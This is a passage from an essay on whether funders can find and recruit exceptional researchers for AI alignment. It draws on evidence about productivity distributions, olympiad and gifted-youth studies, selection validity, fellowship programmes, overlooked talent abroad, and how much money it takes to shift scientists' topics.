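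The lognormal model can show how much output a funder loses by choosing people with an imperfect measure. If the measure correlates *r* with the logarithm of later output, the funder's predictions have a log-SD of *r* times the log-SD of actual output. The table compares the top 1% by actual output with the 1% a funder would choose using a measure with *r* = 0.5.

| Log-SD of output | 99th percentile relative to median | Share of output from the true top 1% | Share from the 1% the funder chooses |
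|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 0.85 (career citations in physics) | 7 times | 7% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 9% | 3.4% |
| 1.5 | 33 times | 20% | 5.8% |

If 1% of researchers produce 2.9% of the output, they average 2.9 times as much per person as the whole field. At the start, each famous scientist had to be worth five good researchers. If a good researcher is an average one, the funder's choices reach that fivefold level only in the bottom row. To reach it with the physicists' log-SD of 0.85, the funder would need a measure with a correlation of about 0.8, while with a log-SD of 1.5, a correlation of 0.45 would be enough.

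Colbourn could fairly reply that he wants people far rarer than one in a hundred. If the funder chose only the top one in 10,000 by the same measure, those chosen would average about 5 times the field's output at a log-SD of 0.85 and 15 times at a log-SD of 1.5. But the measure would have to keep predicting output among people who all score extremely well on it, and medals and world rankings reflect luck as well as ability.

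Among the relevant fields, Daniel and Todd found direct evidence only in science that predicted performance is itself heavy-tailed. They think the same is probably true of many complex tasks where results can range over several orders of magnitude, but they call this debatable. They also argue that a funder who is unsure should lean somewhat towards acting as if it were true, because even a modest chance of very large differences raises the expected value of finding the best people. Still, they were slightly less confident after the review than before it. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary by Todd's organisation, 80,000 Hours, argues that people often overlook these differences and also often oversell them.

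### Cumulative advantage and colleagues

Past success can also directly raise the chance of further success. In the 1970s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed that this process, called cumulative advantage, is enough to produce an inverse-square law like Lotka's, even if everyone starts out equally able.

A two-person example shows how strong the effect can be. Two equally able scientists start with one paper each, and each later paper goes to one of them with a probability proportional to the number they already have. After many papers, every split is equally likely, so half the time one scientist has more than three quarters of the papers. Someone who saw only the final totals would probably conclude that the leader was much better.

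Differences in scientists' records probably reflect both ability and accumulated advantage, because an early success brings money and students, which lead to more papers. A recruiter who hires a scientist with an excellent record might lose part of what produced it, since a laboratory and its staff cannot always move. But some of the advantage could be useful in alignment, where a famous mathematician may attract good students whether or not the fame was wholly deserved.

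In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) measured how much star scientists contribute to their collaborators by studying what happened to co-authors after a star died suddenly. They used sudden deaths because stars choose good collaborators, which would bias a simple comparison of scientists who do and don't work with stars. Among 10,349 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, they identified 112 who had died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. The average star had published 139 papers and worked with 47 co-authors on medical school faculties. The researchers then matched each surviving co-author with a similar scientist whose star collaborator was still alive.

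The surviving co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. If all 47 co-authors of an average star lost that much, the total loss would be roughly the output of two to four average co-authors, on top of the star's own work. Co-authors lost more if they worked on the topics closest to the star's or if their star was more highly cited. Former trainees lost no more than the others, and neither did co-authors whose star was well connected at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas, and that losing a powerful patron would not explain the pattern.

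However, other scientists may gain from a star's death. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later studied the subfields of 452 life scientists who had died early, in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* After the deaths, the stars' collaborators published much less in those subfields, but scientists who had never worked with the stars published 8.6% more on average, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The researchers suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader who is still alive.

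Both studies measured the effects of departures, whereas a recruiting programme would bring researchers into a field. If arrivals work the same way in reverse, a star who joins alignment research would make close colleagues somewhat more productive and might discourage people with different ideas. That would be worthwhile in a field whose researchers agreed on its direction. In alignment, where researchers disagree about which problems matter, discouraging rival approaches could do more harm than the extra papers do good. The second study also suggests that the field a star leaves may lose less than the star's record implies, which would strengthen the case for recruiting.

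### What carries over to alignment

Shockley's product model is probably more useful for alignment than the figures from physics, because it shows how much a single weakness can reduce a researcher's output. Suppose a scientist is 42% better than the median researcher at seven of the eight hurdles, but only a tenth as good at the first, finding a good problem. The seven advantages multiply to about 12, but the one weakness reduces the product to 1.2, hardly better than the median. Yudkowsky's objection to hiring geniuses is, in effect, that most of them would be in this position. If a colleague could supply the right problems, the same scientist would produce as much as 12 median researchers. That would make the few people who can choose problems well very valuable, which fits what hiring managers told MATS Research about the shortage of research taste.

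Citations would be a poor way to check any of this. Everyone who builds chatbots may cite a method that makes them more useful, whether or not the method would help control a system more capable than people. Important safety results may appear in blog posts or internal company documents, and Colbourn wanted his fellows to keep some of theirs confidential. Citation counts also depend on how many people work in a field, so they would undervalue a good idea in a neglected area of alignment.

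A lognormal distribution cannot represent harmful work, because all its values are positive. Daniel and Todd note a related problem with top shares. When negative contributions cancel positive ones, the total shrinks towards zero and the share of the top 1% grows, even if the best people contribute no more than before. The share is undefined when the total is zero. If harm cancelled much of the good, a funder would have to worry as much about who might do damage as about who might do the best work.

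Luck would be a problem for the short contracts that Colbourn proposed. A fellow might finish two papers in a year. If luck mattered as much in alignment as it does in physics, the fellow's *Q* would account for only about 31% of the variance in the average impact of those two papers. A funder who renewed contracts based on the first year's results would mostly be rewarding good luck, even with a perfect measure of impact.

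## Predicting who will be an exceptional researcher

Colbourn's medals and rankings identify people who have already succeeded. To find the next generation, such as the graduate students Colbourn also had in mind, a funder must rely on earlier signs. Psychologists and economists have followed talented children well into adulthood, so we know roughly how well a high score at 12 or 17 predicts a career in research.

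### Testing 12-year-olds

Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, and it now follows more than 5,000 people. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how SMPY found them. Most had scored in the top 3% on a routine school test. At about 12 or 13 they took the SAT, a college entrance test meant for students four or five years older. Routine tests are too easy for such children, so their scores bunch together at the top. The SAT spreads them out, which is useful because more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%.

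Twenty years later, 30% of participants who had scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part (about the top 1 in 200 children at that age) had a doctorate, as did 50% of those who had scored at least 700 (about the top 1 in 10,000). The rate for the US population was 1%, counting degrees in law and medicine.

*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) reports on another 259 children at the 1-in-10,000 level, found through Duke University's talent search. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 7.5% had tenure, including 4.3% at research-intensive universities. The two SMPY groups from the 1970s were much less selective, but *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell) reports that 4.1% of their members had tenure at a major research university four decades later. Together, the two groups had also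 secured 681 patents and published 7,572 refereed articles.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 SMPY participants, all in the top 1%, into quarters by their scores at 13 and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. They found no sign that scores stop mattering somewhere in the top 1%. The two tenure figures might suggest otherwise, but they are less reliable than comparisons within SMPY because the groups differed in age and the studies may have counted different universities.

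Even so, most doctorates go to people who would not have qualified. If 30% of people in the top 1 in 200 earned a doctorate, they would hold 15% of all doctorates. The other 85% would belong to people with lower scores, because there are so many more of them.

A doctorate is also a low bar for a funder looking for another von Neumann. SMPY ran programmes for gifted children, including summer courses that covered a year of high-school chemistry or mathematics in three weeks, so the teaching may explain some of their later success. Lubinski and Benbow found that strong spatial ability and an interest in investigation also helped to distinguish future scientists from other gifted children, so ability alone was not enough to make a scientist.

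### Olympiad scores and mathematical careers

The International Mathematical Olympiad is closer to what Colbourn wanted. Each country sends up to six school students to solve six problems worth seven points each. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 participants from 1981 to 2000, using records of doctorates, publications and citations up to 2015. About 22% had earned a PhD in mathematics, 1% had earned the distinction of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, and 0.2% had won a Fields Medal.

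The average score was 16 out of 42, with an SD of 11. Agarwal and Gaule adjusted for country and year, and found that each extra point went with:

- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a mathematics PhD
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations
- a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of speaking at the congress
- a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of a Fields Medal.

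Over one standard deviation, the last figure comes to a third of a percentage point, which is more than the average contestant's chance of winning. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on the easy ones.

Agarwal and Gaule also compared the 145 gold medallists who went on to earn a mathematics PhD with 9,049 people who had PhDs from the ten top-ranked universities. The gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal. The exact ratio is uncertain because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants (0.2%) won one, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

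Contestants from poor countries went on to achieve less in mathematics than contestants from rich countries with the same score. About 26% of those from high-income countries earned a mathematics PhD, and the rate for those with the same score from low-income countries was about 15 percentage points lower. Agarwal and Gaule report that the low-income group also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, but they read those percentages directly from a logarithmic scale. Converted correctly, the gaps are closer to 29% and 43%. They could not establish the cause. Poorer countries tend to have worse universities, and academic careers there may be less attractive, but contestants from these countries might also have trained harder to reach the same score, or cared less about mathematics for its own sake.

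Agarwal and Gaule stress that nobody needs olympiad success to become a good mathematician. According to the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (2026), two of this year's four medalists had competed in the olympiad, and both had won gold. One of them, Tsimerman, had a perfect score in 2004. A funder searching only among olympiad contestants would have missed the other two, John Pardon and Hong Wang.

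### Why the top scorer is rarely the top performer

Missing half the winners is no sign of a bad test. It happens with any test that predicts performance imperfectly, and the effect is strongest at the extremes. If test scores and performance both follow bell curves and correlate *r*, then, measuring both in SDs from the average,

expected performance = *r* × test score

If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with job performance, someone 4 SDs above average on the test should, on average, be 2 SDs above average in performance. This *regression to the mean* happens because a test score partly reflects luck and skills that the job does not use. The people with the very highest scores have usually had better luck and more of those skills than average.

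Performance still varies around that average of 2 SDs. About 1% of people who score 4 SDs above the mean on the test will also perform at 4 SDs or better. That is about 330 times the rate in the general population, so the test is extremely informative, but about 99 of every 100 people who score that high will perform below that level.

In a population of a million, about 32 people would score more than 4 SDs above the mean on the test, and about 32 would perform more than 4 SDs above the mean. On average, fewer than one person would do both. The typical top performer would have scored only about 2 SDs above the mean, a score that about 23,000 people would match or exceed.

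A funder can compensate for an imperfect test by admitting more people. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a programme whose test correlates 0.5 with later performance. The top scorer has only a few percent chance of becoming the best researcher among them. To have an even chance of including the best one, the programme would have to admit roughly the top 50.

Regression also means that new recruits will tend to disappoint. *Decision System Engineering* (2026), a survey of bias and noise in decisions, applies the same reasoning to people whose performance drops after a promotion. Competition between employers makes the problem worse, because if several organisations bid for the same mathematician, the one that has overestimated her most will probably get her. Something similar happens in auctions. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the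 second-highest bids to $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winner paid $10.01.

### Early stars and later ones

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, chess and music. They found that in sport and chess, the best young performers and the best adults are nearly 90% different people, and they argue that regression to the mean doesn't fully explain this.

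That figure depends on an unusual measure. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not done so as juniors. Güllich and colleagues instead calculate what percentage of the people in either group were not in both. By this measure, two groups of equal size that shared half their members would be 67% different. They also report that the top 1% of children in cognitive ability and the top 5% of earners in their mid-30s are 99% different. But the second group is five times as large, so the figure would be 80% even if all of those children became top earners.

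The same review contains the best argument for paying attention to early stars. The odds of competing internationally as an adult were 49 times as high for athletes who had done so as juniors as for other young athletes. Most adult stars still come from the second group because it includes more than 99% of young athletes, even though each of them has a very small chance.

The more surprising claim is that, among the very best adults, those who reached the highest level had done worse when young than those just below them. Early in the period before their award, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower in citations than 1,595 nominees who never won. In a comparison of only 24 chess players, those who had ranked in the world's top three were 48 rating points ahead of those who had peaked at fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points behind them at age 14. Nobel laureates had also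 spent more time on other disciplines and pursuits than winners of lesser awards. Güllich and colleagues conclude that early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that aim to produce world-class adults.

Critics replied that the pattern could come from the way the samples were chosen. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics, and also finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of early success.

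Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*. Suppose a committee nominates scientists whose early reputation and later work, each scored out of 10, add up to at least 12. Someone with 9 for reputation needs only 3 for later work, while someone with 3 for reputation needs 9. Among the nominees, a better early reputation tends to go with worse later work, even if the two are unrelated among scientists in general.

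Güllich and colleagues considered a different statistical explanation, *range restriction*, in which a correlation weakens because everyone in a sample has similar values. If early and adult performance correlate 0.5 in the population, they correlate only about 0.18 among the top 1% of adults. Güllich and colleagues answer that range restriction could not turn a positive relationship negative. That is true in the simple bell-curve model, but it does not rule out Berkson's paradox, which can reverse a relationship when early success also helps people get into the sample. This seems plausible for Nobel nominees, some of whom may have been nominated because of an early reputation. In the sample of 24 chess players, a weak positive correlation could easily come out negative by chance.

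Most of the best researchers will not have been early stars, so a funder has reason to look beyond that group. But the evidence gives little reason to prefer people with unremarkable early records.

### Interviews, ability tests and work samples

An organisation hiring adults can also interview them or set them work. Personnel psychologists judge such methods by their *predictive validity*, the correlation between the result and later job performance. For more than twenty years, most relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put the validity of general mental ability tests at 0.51 and of work samples at 0.54.

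*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of these figures were too high. The table gives the old and new estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column repeats the earlier calculation for 1,000 applicants, using bell curves and the new estimates.

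| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Admissions needed for an even chance of including the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | about 90 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | about 100 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | about 140 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | about 160 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | about 270 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | about 410 |

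The 2023 article also lists a newer estimate of 0.23 for mental ability tests.

The dispute is about how to correct for range restriction. An employer can observe the job performance only of people it hires. If it hired the applicants with the highest test scores, the test will appear to predict performance less well among its staff than it would among all applicants. When an employer hires the top-scoring half of applicants, the standard deviation of their test scores is 0.60 times that of all applicants, and the standard correction raises the observed correlation by about two thirds.

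That correction suits studies that test applicants and follow those hired. But about 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, who had been hired some other way, perhaps by interview. Selecting by interview narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that interview and test scores are correlated. Sackett and colleagues calculate that if the correlation is 0.5 or less, and the employer hires more than one applicant in ten, the SD of test scores stays at 0.90 or more. The right correction is then usually under 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction from the first kind of study to both kinds. Where the amount of restriction is unknown, Sackett and colleagues prefer not to correct.

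Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the case for leaving these studies uncorrected. If the staff had been strictly selected on something close to the test, the uncorrected figure would be too low. Other critics object that the revision does not control for job complexity. The true figure for mental ability tests could therefore be well above 0.31. The objection about complexity would matter particularly to a funder hiring for research.

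A funder who wants recruits worth five average researchers each needs a selection method whose scores correlate with performance at between 0.45 and 0.8, depending on how unequal researchers' output is. Even the structured interview falls just short of 0.45 on the revised estimates. Combining methods helps. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity of 0.47 across all combinations of five common measures. But validity varies between workplaces, and in about one in ten a structured interview has a validity below 0.18.

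Colbourn's retreat, with its seminars and dinners, would work much like an unstructured interview unless the hosts gave every guest the same tasks and agreed beforehand how to score them. Even then, nobody could calculate the retreat's predictive validity without an agreed measure of good alignment research.

### How alignment programmes select

Alignment programmes deal with part of this problem by watching people do research. MATS, which had 631 alumni by its latest call for applications, admits fellows to a 12-week project under an experienced mentor. Applicants without experience in machine learning can still get in if they demonstrate strong reasoning and research potential. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed. Most of the selection must therefore happen at admission, when MATS knows least about applicants.

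The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and has taken more than 200 people since early 2025. Anthropic requires neither a PhD nor published papers and says it cares far more about an applicant's ability to do research than about credentials. More than 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time. The fellowship therefore also gives the company a very long work sample on which to base hiring decisions.

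Four months of real research should be more informative than an afternoon's test. Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with the mentor. A mentor can therefore judge how well a fellow carries out a project better than they can judge the fellow's research taste, because the ideas came from the mentors.

MATS reports that 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In its earlier call for the summer 2026 programme, it put the share of all alumni at about 80%. People who apply to MATS already want to work in the field, however, and some would have entered it without the fellowship. If, hypothetically, 60% of the applicants MATS narrowly rejected also ended up in AI safety, the fellowship would have added about 15 percentage points to the 75%, and the other 60 would reflect who applied and whom MATS chose.

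The same gap makes it hard to tell how well the programmes select applicants. If nobody tracks what rejected applicants go on to do, a programme that turned away its best candidates would look as successful as one that admitted them. Anthropic's hiring figure is also harder to interpret because it depends on how many people the company wants to employ.

MATS or Anthropic could learn much more by scoring every applicant to their fellowships, admitting some of the borderline ones by lottery, and checking what all the applicants were doing a few years later. Comparing the lottery's winners and losers would show how much the fellowship changes careers. Comparing all the applicants' scores with what they did later, including those rejected outright, would show whether the application predicts who stays in the field. Experienced researchers would have to judge the applicants' later work, without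 knowing who had been admitted, to show whether the application also predicts good research.

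## Talented people who never become researchers

MATS and Anthropic can choose only among people who apply, and some very able people never reach the point of applying. Ervin Macic, a Bosnian student, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, researched AI while still at school and hoped to join an AI lab to make the technology safe. According to The Straits Times' *How to spot a genius* (2025), he had to turn down a place at Oxford because the fees of £60,000 a year were five times his family's income. He went to the University of Sarajevo instead, where he sat programming exams on a decades-old IBM computer.

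A funder could look for people like Macic before trying to create more capable people. They are already alive, so the funder wouldn't have to wait for a technology to mature or for a newborn to grow up. This approach also seems more likely to succeed, because a funder can test their ability directly and universities already know how to teach them. But it works only if there are many such people, a funder can find them, and money would remove whatever keeps them from becoming researchers.

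### Lost Einsteins in America and Finland

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell et al., 2019) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors. For people born in the early 1980s, the data also included their parents' income. Among children from the richest 1% of families, 8.3 per 1,000 became inventors, compared with 0.84 per 1,000 from families below the median income (slides of the results published by Brookings, 2017). The most highly cited patents show a similar pattern, so the missing inventors, whom the researchers called "lost Einsteins", probably include some very good ones.

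Bell and colleagues used maths scores from New York City schools to test whether richer children become inventors more often because they are more able. Scores at about age 8 explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children, and scores at about 13 explained about half. Opportunity Insights, Chetty's research group, adds that poor children who scored in the top 5% at about age 8 were no more likely to become inventors than rich children with below-average scores.

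Growing up near inventors also seems to matter. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors, especially if they moved young. They also tended to invent in the same kinds of technology as the adults around them, which differences in general ability would not explain. Girls were influenced by female inventors but not male ones.

The study is better evidence of lost inventors than of lost Einsteins, because a school test for 8-year-olds cannot distinguish the one child in 10,000 from the rest of the top 5%. The gap that test scores don't explain may also partly reflect differences in ability that the test missed.

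Finland offers a check on this because its army gives conscripts an IQ test. Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen (2017) found in *The Social Origins of Inventors* that parental income predicted invention much less well once they accounted for the son's IQ and his parents' education. Parental income still mattered, and a high IQ raised a son's chance of inventing by more if his father was well paid. This suggests that some able sons of poorer men missed the chance to become inventors.

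The same economists then asked why Finland has a gap despite its low inequality and free universities. Children of the richest Finns are about ten times as likely to invent as children of the poorest, much as in America. In *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), they used data on 1.45 million people, including 9,844 inventors, and found that parents' education accounted for much of the link with income. To test whether education itself was a cause, they compared parents who had lived at different distances from a university at 19. Those who lived closer were more likely to get a master's degree, and the extra education made their children more likely to invent. The researchers adjusted for local conditions, but this result still assumes that distance had no other connection with the children's prospects.

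Aghion and colleagues also found that parents' education mattered less after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the early 1970s. Better schools can therefore recover some lost talent. A scholarship would do little for a Finn who already has free university and never thought of becoming an inventor, but money would have helped Macic much more, because he knew what he wanted to do and could not pay for it.

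### Finding them by testing everyone

Until 2005, children in a large Florida school district usually entered the gifted programme only if a parent or teacher referred them for an IQ test. They needed a score of 130, or 116 if they were still learning English or qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches. The district then began giving every second-grader, aged about 7 or 8, a non-verbal reasoning test lasting less than an hour, and referred high scorers for a full IQ test. Card and Giuliano (2016), in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students*, compared the two year groups before the change with the two after it.

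The share of pupils in the gifted programme rose from 3.3% to 5.5%. Among disadvantaged pupils, to whom a lower threshold applied, it rose from 1.4% to 4.3%. After adjustment for existing trends, the increase among disadvantaged pupils was 2.5 percentage points instead of 2.9, and there was no clear increase among other pupils. The newly identified children had IQs similar to those of the children adults had already been nominating, and many were well above the threshold. The district suspended the screening in 2010 after budget cuts, and by 2011 the gifted share had returned to its original level.

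*Can Gifted Education Help Higher-Ability Boys from Disadvantaged Backgrounds?* (Card, Chyn and Giuliano, 2024), a later study of disadvantaged pupils, found that entering the programme made boys who had only just qualified about 50% more likely to enter college. The effect on girls was small, and neither group did better on standardised tests. Card and colleagues suggest that the programme improved the boys' motivation and similar skills.

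About one person in seven has an IQ of 116 or more, so a funder looking for exceptional researchers would have to give the high scorers a much harder test, as the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth did with the SAT. Poor countries often lack even an initial test. *The Talent Equation* (IMF, 2025) notes that many pupils in remote or deprived regions may never take a conventional test, and that such tests can overlook unconventional thinkers.

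Olympiads also miss talented people. In *Medal Factories* (Agarwal, Gaule and Lee), population and income explain about half of the variation in countries' results, and several countries in Africa and the Middle East do worse than those two factors predict. Weak results in such a country may mean that nobody has organised a good search for talent there.

### What happens when olympiad medallists move

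Olympiad medallists have already been identified as talented, so their careers are a good test of whether money and a better university would help. *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) followed about 2,200 people who won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Among medallists from the same country with the same score, those who moved to the United States had about 5.2 times the citation-weighted output in mathematics of those who stayed at home, and those who moved to Britain had about 2.8 times. Those who moved to the United States were also about 5 percentage points more likely to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where only 0.8% of those who stayed at home had spoken.

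In 2019 the same researchers surveyed 610 more recent contestants. Of those from developing countries, 66% would have liked to study in the United States, but only 25% did. More than half (57%) said that tuition or living costs were a very important reason for not applying there, while only 11 to 15% of all respondents said this of the immigration climate. Asked to choose, 81% of those from developing countries preferred a funded place at a lower-ranked university to an unfunded one at a top university such as Stanford. Visas may matter more now, since the survey predates the pandemic.

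Agarwal and colleagues estimated that if every contestant who wanted to study in America could, the scientific output of each future cohort would rise by 42%. They mistakenly used 4.2 as the ratio of migrants' output to stayers', when 4.2 is the extra output migrants produce for each unit stayers produce. Correcting this for all migrants gives 44%. The published version, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (2023), puts the gain at up to 50%.

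All these estimates assume that moving caused the whole difference. Olympiad scores measure ability at about 18, but the people who moved may also have been more interested in mathematics. The researchers could trace only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest had stayed at home. People who have left research are harder to trace, so this probably made those who stayed look less productive than they were. The published version partly addresses these concerns, because it attributes most of the gap to differences between academics in America and those at home, and less to who became an academic. Even if moving caused only half of the extra output, the same calculation would give a gain of 29%.

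### Counting the people above a threshold

If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 31,600 is more than four standard deviations above average. That is roughly 260,000 of the 8.3 billion people alive, and 4,100 of the 130 million or so children born each year. By comparison, about 1,000 students a year win medals at the international science olympiads, according to *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang), and many of them would fall short of four standard deviations.

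The figure of 260,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of five or more. Test publishers set their scales using samples of a few thousand people, and a sample of 3,000 would usually contain nobody above four SDs, so they cannot check whether the curve still holds there. Small errors also grow enormously that far out:

| Assumption | People above the mark |
|---|---|
| Bell curve with the standard average and spread | 260,000 |
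| Spread 10% wider | 1.1 million |
| Spread 10% narrower | 37,000 |
| Average half an SD lower | 28,000 |

The last row is a real possibility if the mark comes from a test scaled in rich countries, because poor schooling and ill health lower scores elsewhere.

Most of these people would not become researchers even with every advantage. Only 4.3% of the Duke children at the 1-in-10,000 level, who grew up in a rich country, had tenure at a research-intensive university by age 40. IMF (2025) estimates that about 90% of young people live in developing economies. If the bell curve holds, about 37,000 people aged 13 to 22 in those economies are more than four SDs above the mean. At the Duke rate, about 1,600 of them would become tenured researchers if they had the same opportunities as the Duke children. If one in a hundred of those researchers chose alignment, the field would gain about 16 people.

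A funder that first asked candidates about their interests could do much better than one in a hundred. Macic, for example, wanted to work on AI safety before anyone offered him anything.

### How long each kind of person would take

The time between spending money and getting useful research depends mostly on the person's age. These rough estimates assume degrees of ordinary length and a short research fellowship like those MATS and Anthropic offer to people without a doctorate.

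| Person | First useful research | Ready to direct others |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist in a country without research funding | Within about a year | A few years |
| 20-year-old student | 2 to 3 years | About 10 years |
| 13-year-old prodigy | About 9 years | 15 years or more |

The scientist is by far the fastest option but has to learn a new field, and may have gone years without good colleagues. The student would mostly add to the supply of talented juniors, which hiring managers told MATS Research was already plentiful. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a six-year race with AI companies. The prodigy, now 13, would be 19 by the end of it, but is still thirteen years ahead of any child born today.

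### Programmes that pay for overlooked talent

The Global Talent Fund, which pays for olympiad medallists to study at leading universities, launched its scholarship programme in 2023. Its first cohort had more than 30 students, according to the Center for Global Development. In 2026 XTX Markets (2026), a London trading firm, committed $40 million to the fund over several years to pay for 150 scholarships, support national olympiads and expand research on talent. Even if all the money went on scholarships, each would cost about $267,000, so Colbourn's $5 million for one famous scientist would pay for about 19 students. Places are still few; the University of Warwick, one of the partners, offers six.

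Such scholarships may take talent away from countries that can least spare it. The Center for Global Development argues that this worry overlooks what the students want. In Bulgaria, the research institute INSAIT tries to keep talented students at home by combining a degree at Sofia University with AI research and internships. It admitted six young mathematicians in 2025. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University gives grants to people with new ideas for finding scientific talent early.

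These programmes are too young to have produced many researchers. The first Global Talent Fund scholars would have reached the end of a three-year degree only in 2026. Much of the evidence for such scholarships also comes from Agarwal and Gaule, who publish some of their papers through the fund. They have begun to test the fund's ideas more rigorously. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026), they randomly assigned 620 gifted students from 44 countries, nominated by national olympiad organisations, to either an 18-week advanced training course or a comparison group. The trial measures how much mathematics the students learn, and finding out how many become researchers would require following both groups for another decade.

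### Why a wider search barely raises the ceiling

People who favour enhancement can object that all this would only find more people like current researchers, who they think cannot solve alignment.

The bell curve supports part of this objection. If only a billion people now have a real chance of becoming scientists, the most able of them should be about 6.0 SDs above average. If all 8.3 billion had that chance, the most able should be about 6.3 SDs above average, a gain of only about 5 IQ points. The maximum rises very slowly as the number of people grows. Raising everyone's ability by one SD would raise the maximum by 15 IQ points.

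The wider search does much more to increase the number of people near the top. If ability is distributed the same way in both groups, there would be about eight times as many people above any given level, and the odds would be about seven to one that the most able person alive is among those who never had a chance. A wider search would help a great deal if alignment needs many more excellent researchers, or one more person as able as von Neumann. But Yudkowsky and Soares think it needs people a step or two beyond him, and a search of living people is very unlikely to find them.

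## Whether money changes what top scientists work on

If a wider search is unlikely to find anyone much more capable than today's best scientists, recruiting depends on persuading those scientists to change what they work on. Yudkowsky's advisers told him money would not persuade them, because people at Tao's level follow their interests. Hedge funds and technology companies have presumably approached many of them already, so those still at universities may be those who care least about money. Colbourn accepts this, but asks whether any prestigious non-profit with a mission to help the world has ever made such an offer. Economists have studied smaller versions of this choice, in which scientists weigh money against their subject or their freedom to publish.

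### The price of a new subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most grant applicants propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside $2–3 million for each call. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. Scientists who already work near a call's topic can apply without changing their research much, while others would have to change it more. If those others apply only when more money is on offer, the extra amount indicates how much funding it takes to get them to make the larger change.

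Myers measured distance by comparing the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The algorithm gives each topic in a document a weight:

weight = (how prominent the topic is in the document) × √(1 / how common it is in the literature)

It then multiplies each topic's weights in the two documents and adds up the results. Two papers about the same rare virus therefore get a much higher similarity score than two papers that only have mice in common.

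Myers applied this to 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. In the average pairing, the chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. His model of that chance was, in outline:

chance of applying = *F*(similarity) + *G*(money) + effect of expected competition + other features of the call

Myers found that a funder would have to offer roughly four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to make up for a topic being one standard deviation further from a scientist's current work. These figures come from the abstract of his working paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

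One SD is a small move. In Myers's example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019), he estimates that scientists would expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Similarity influenced who applied much more than money did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

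The grants changed what the winners studied, at least for a while. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

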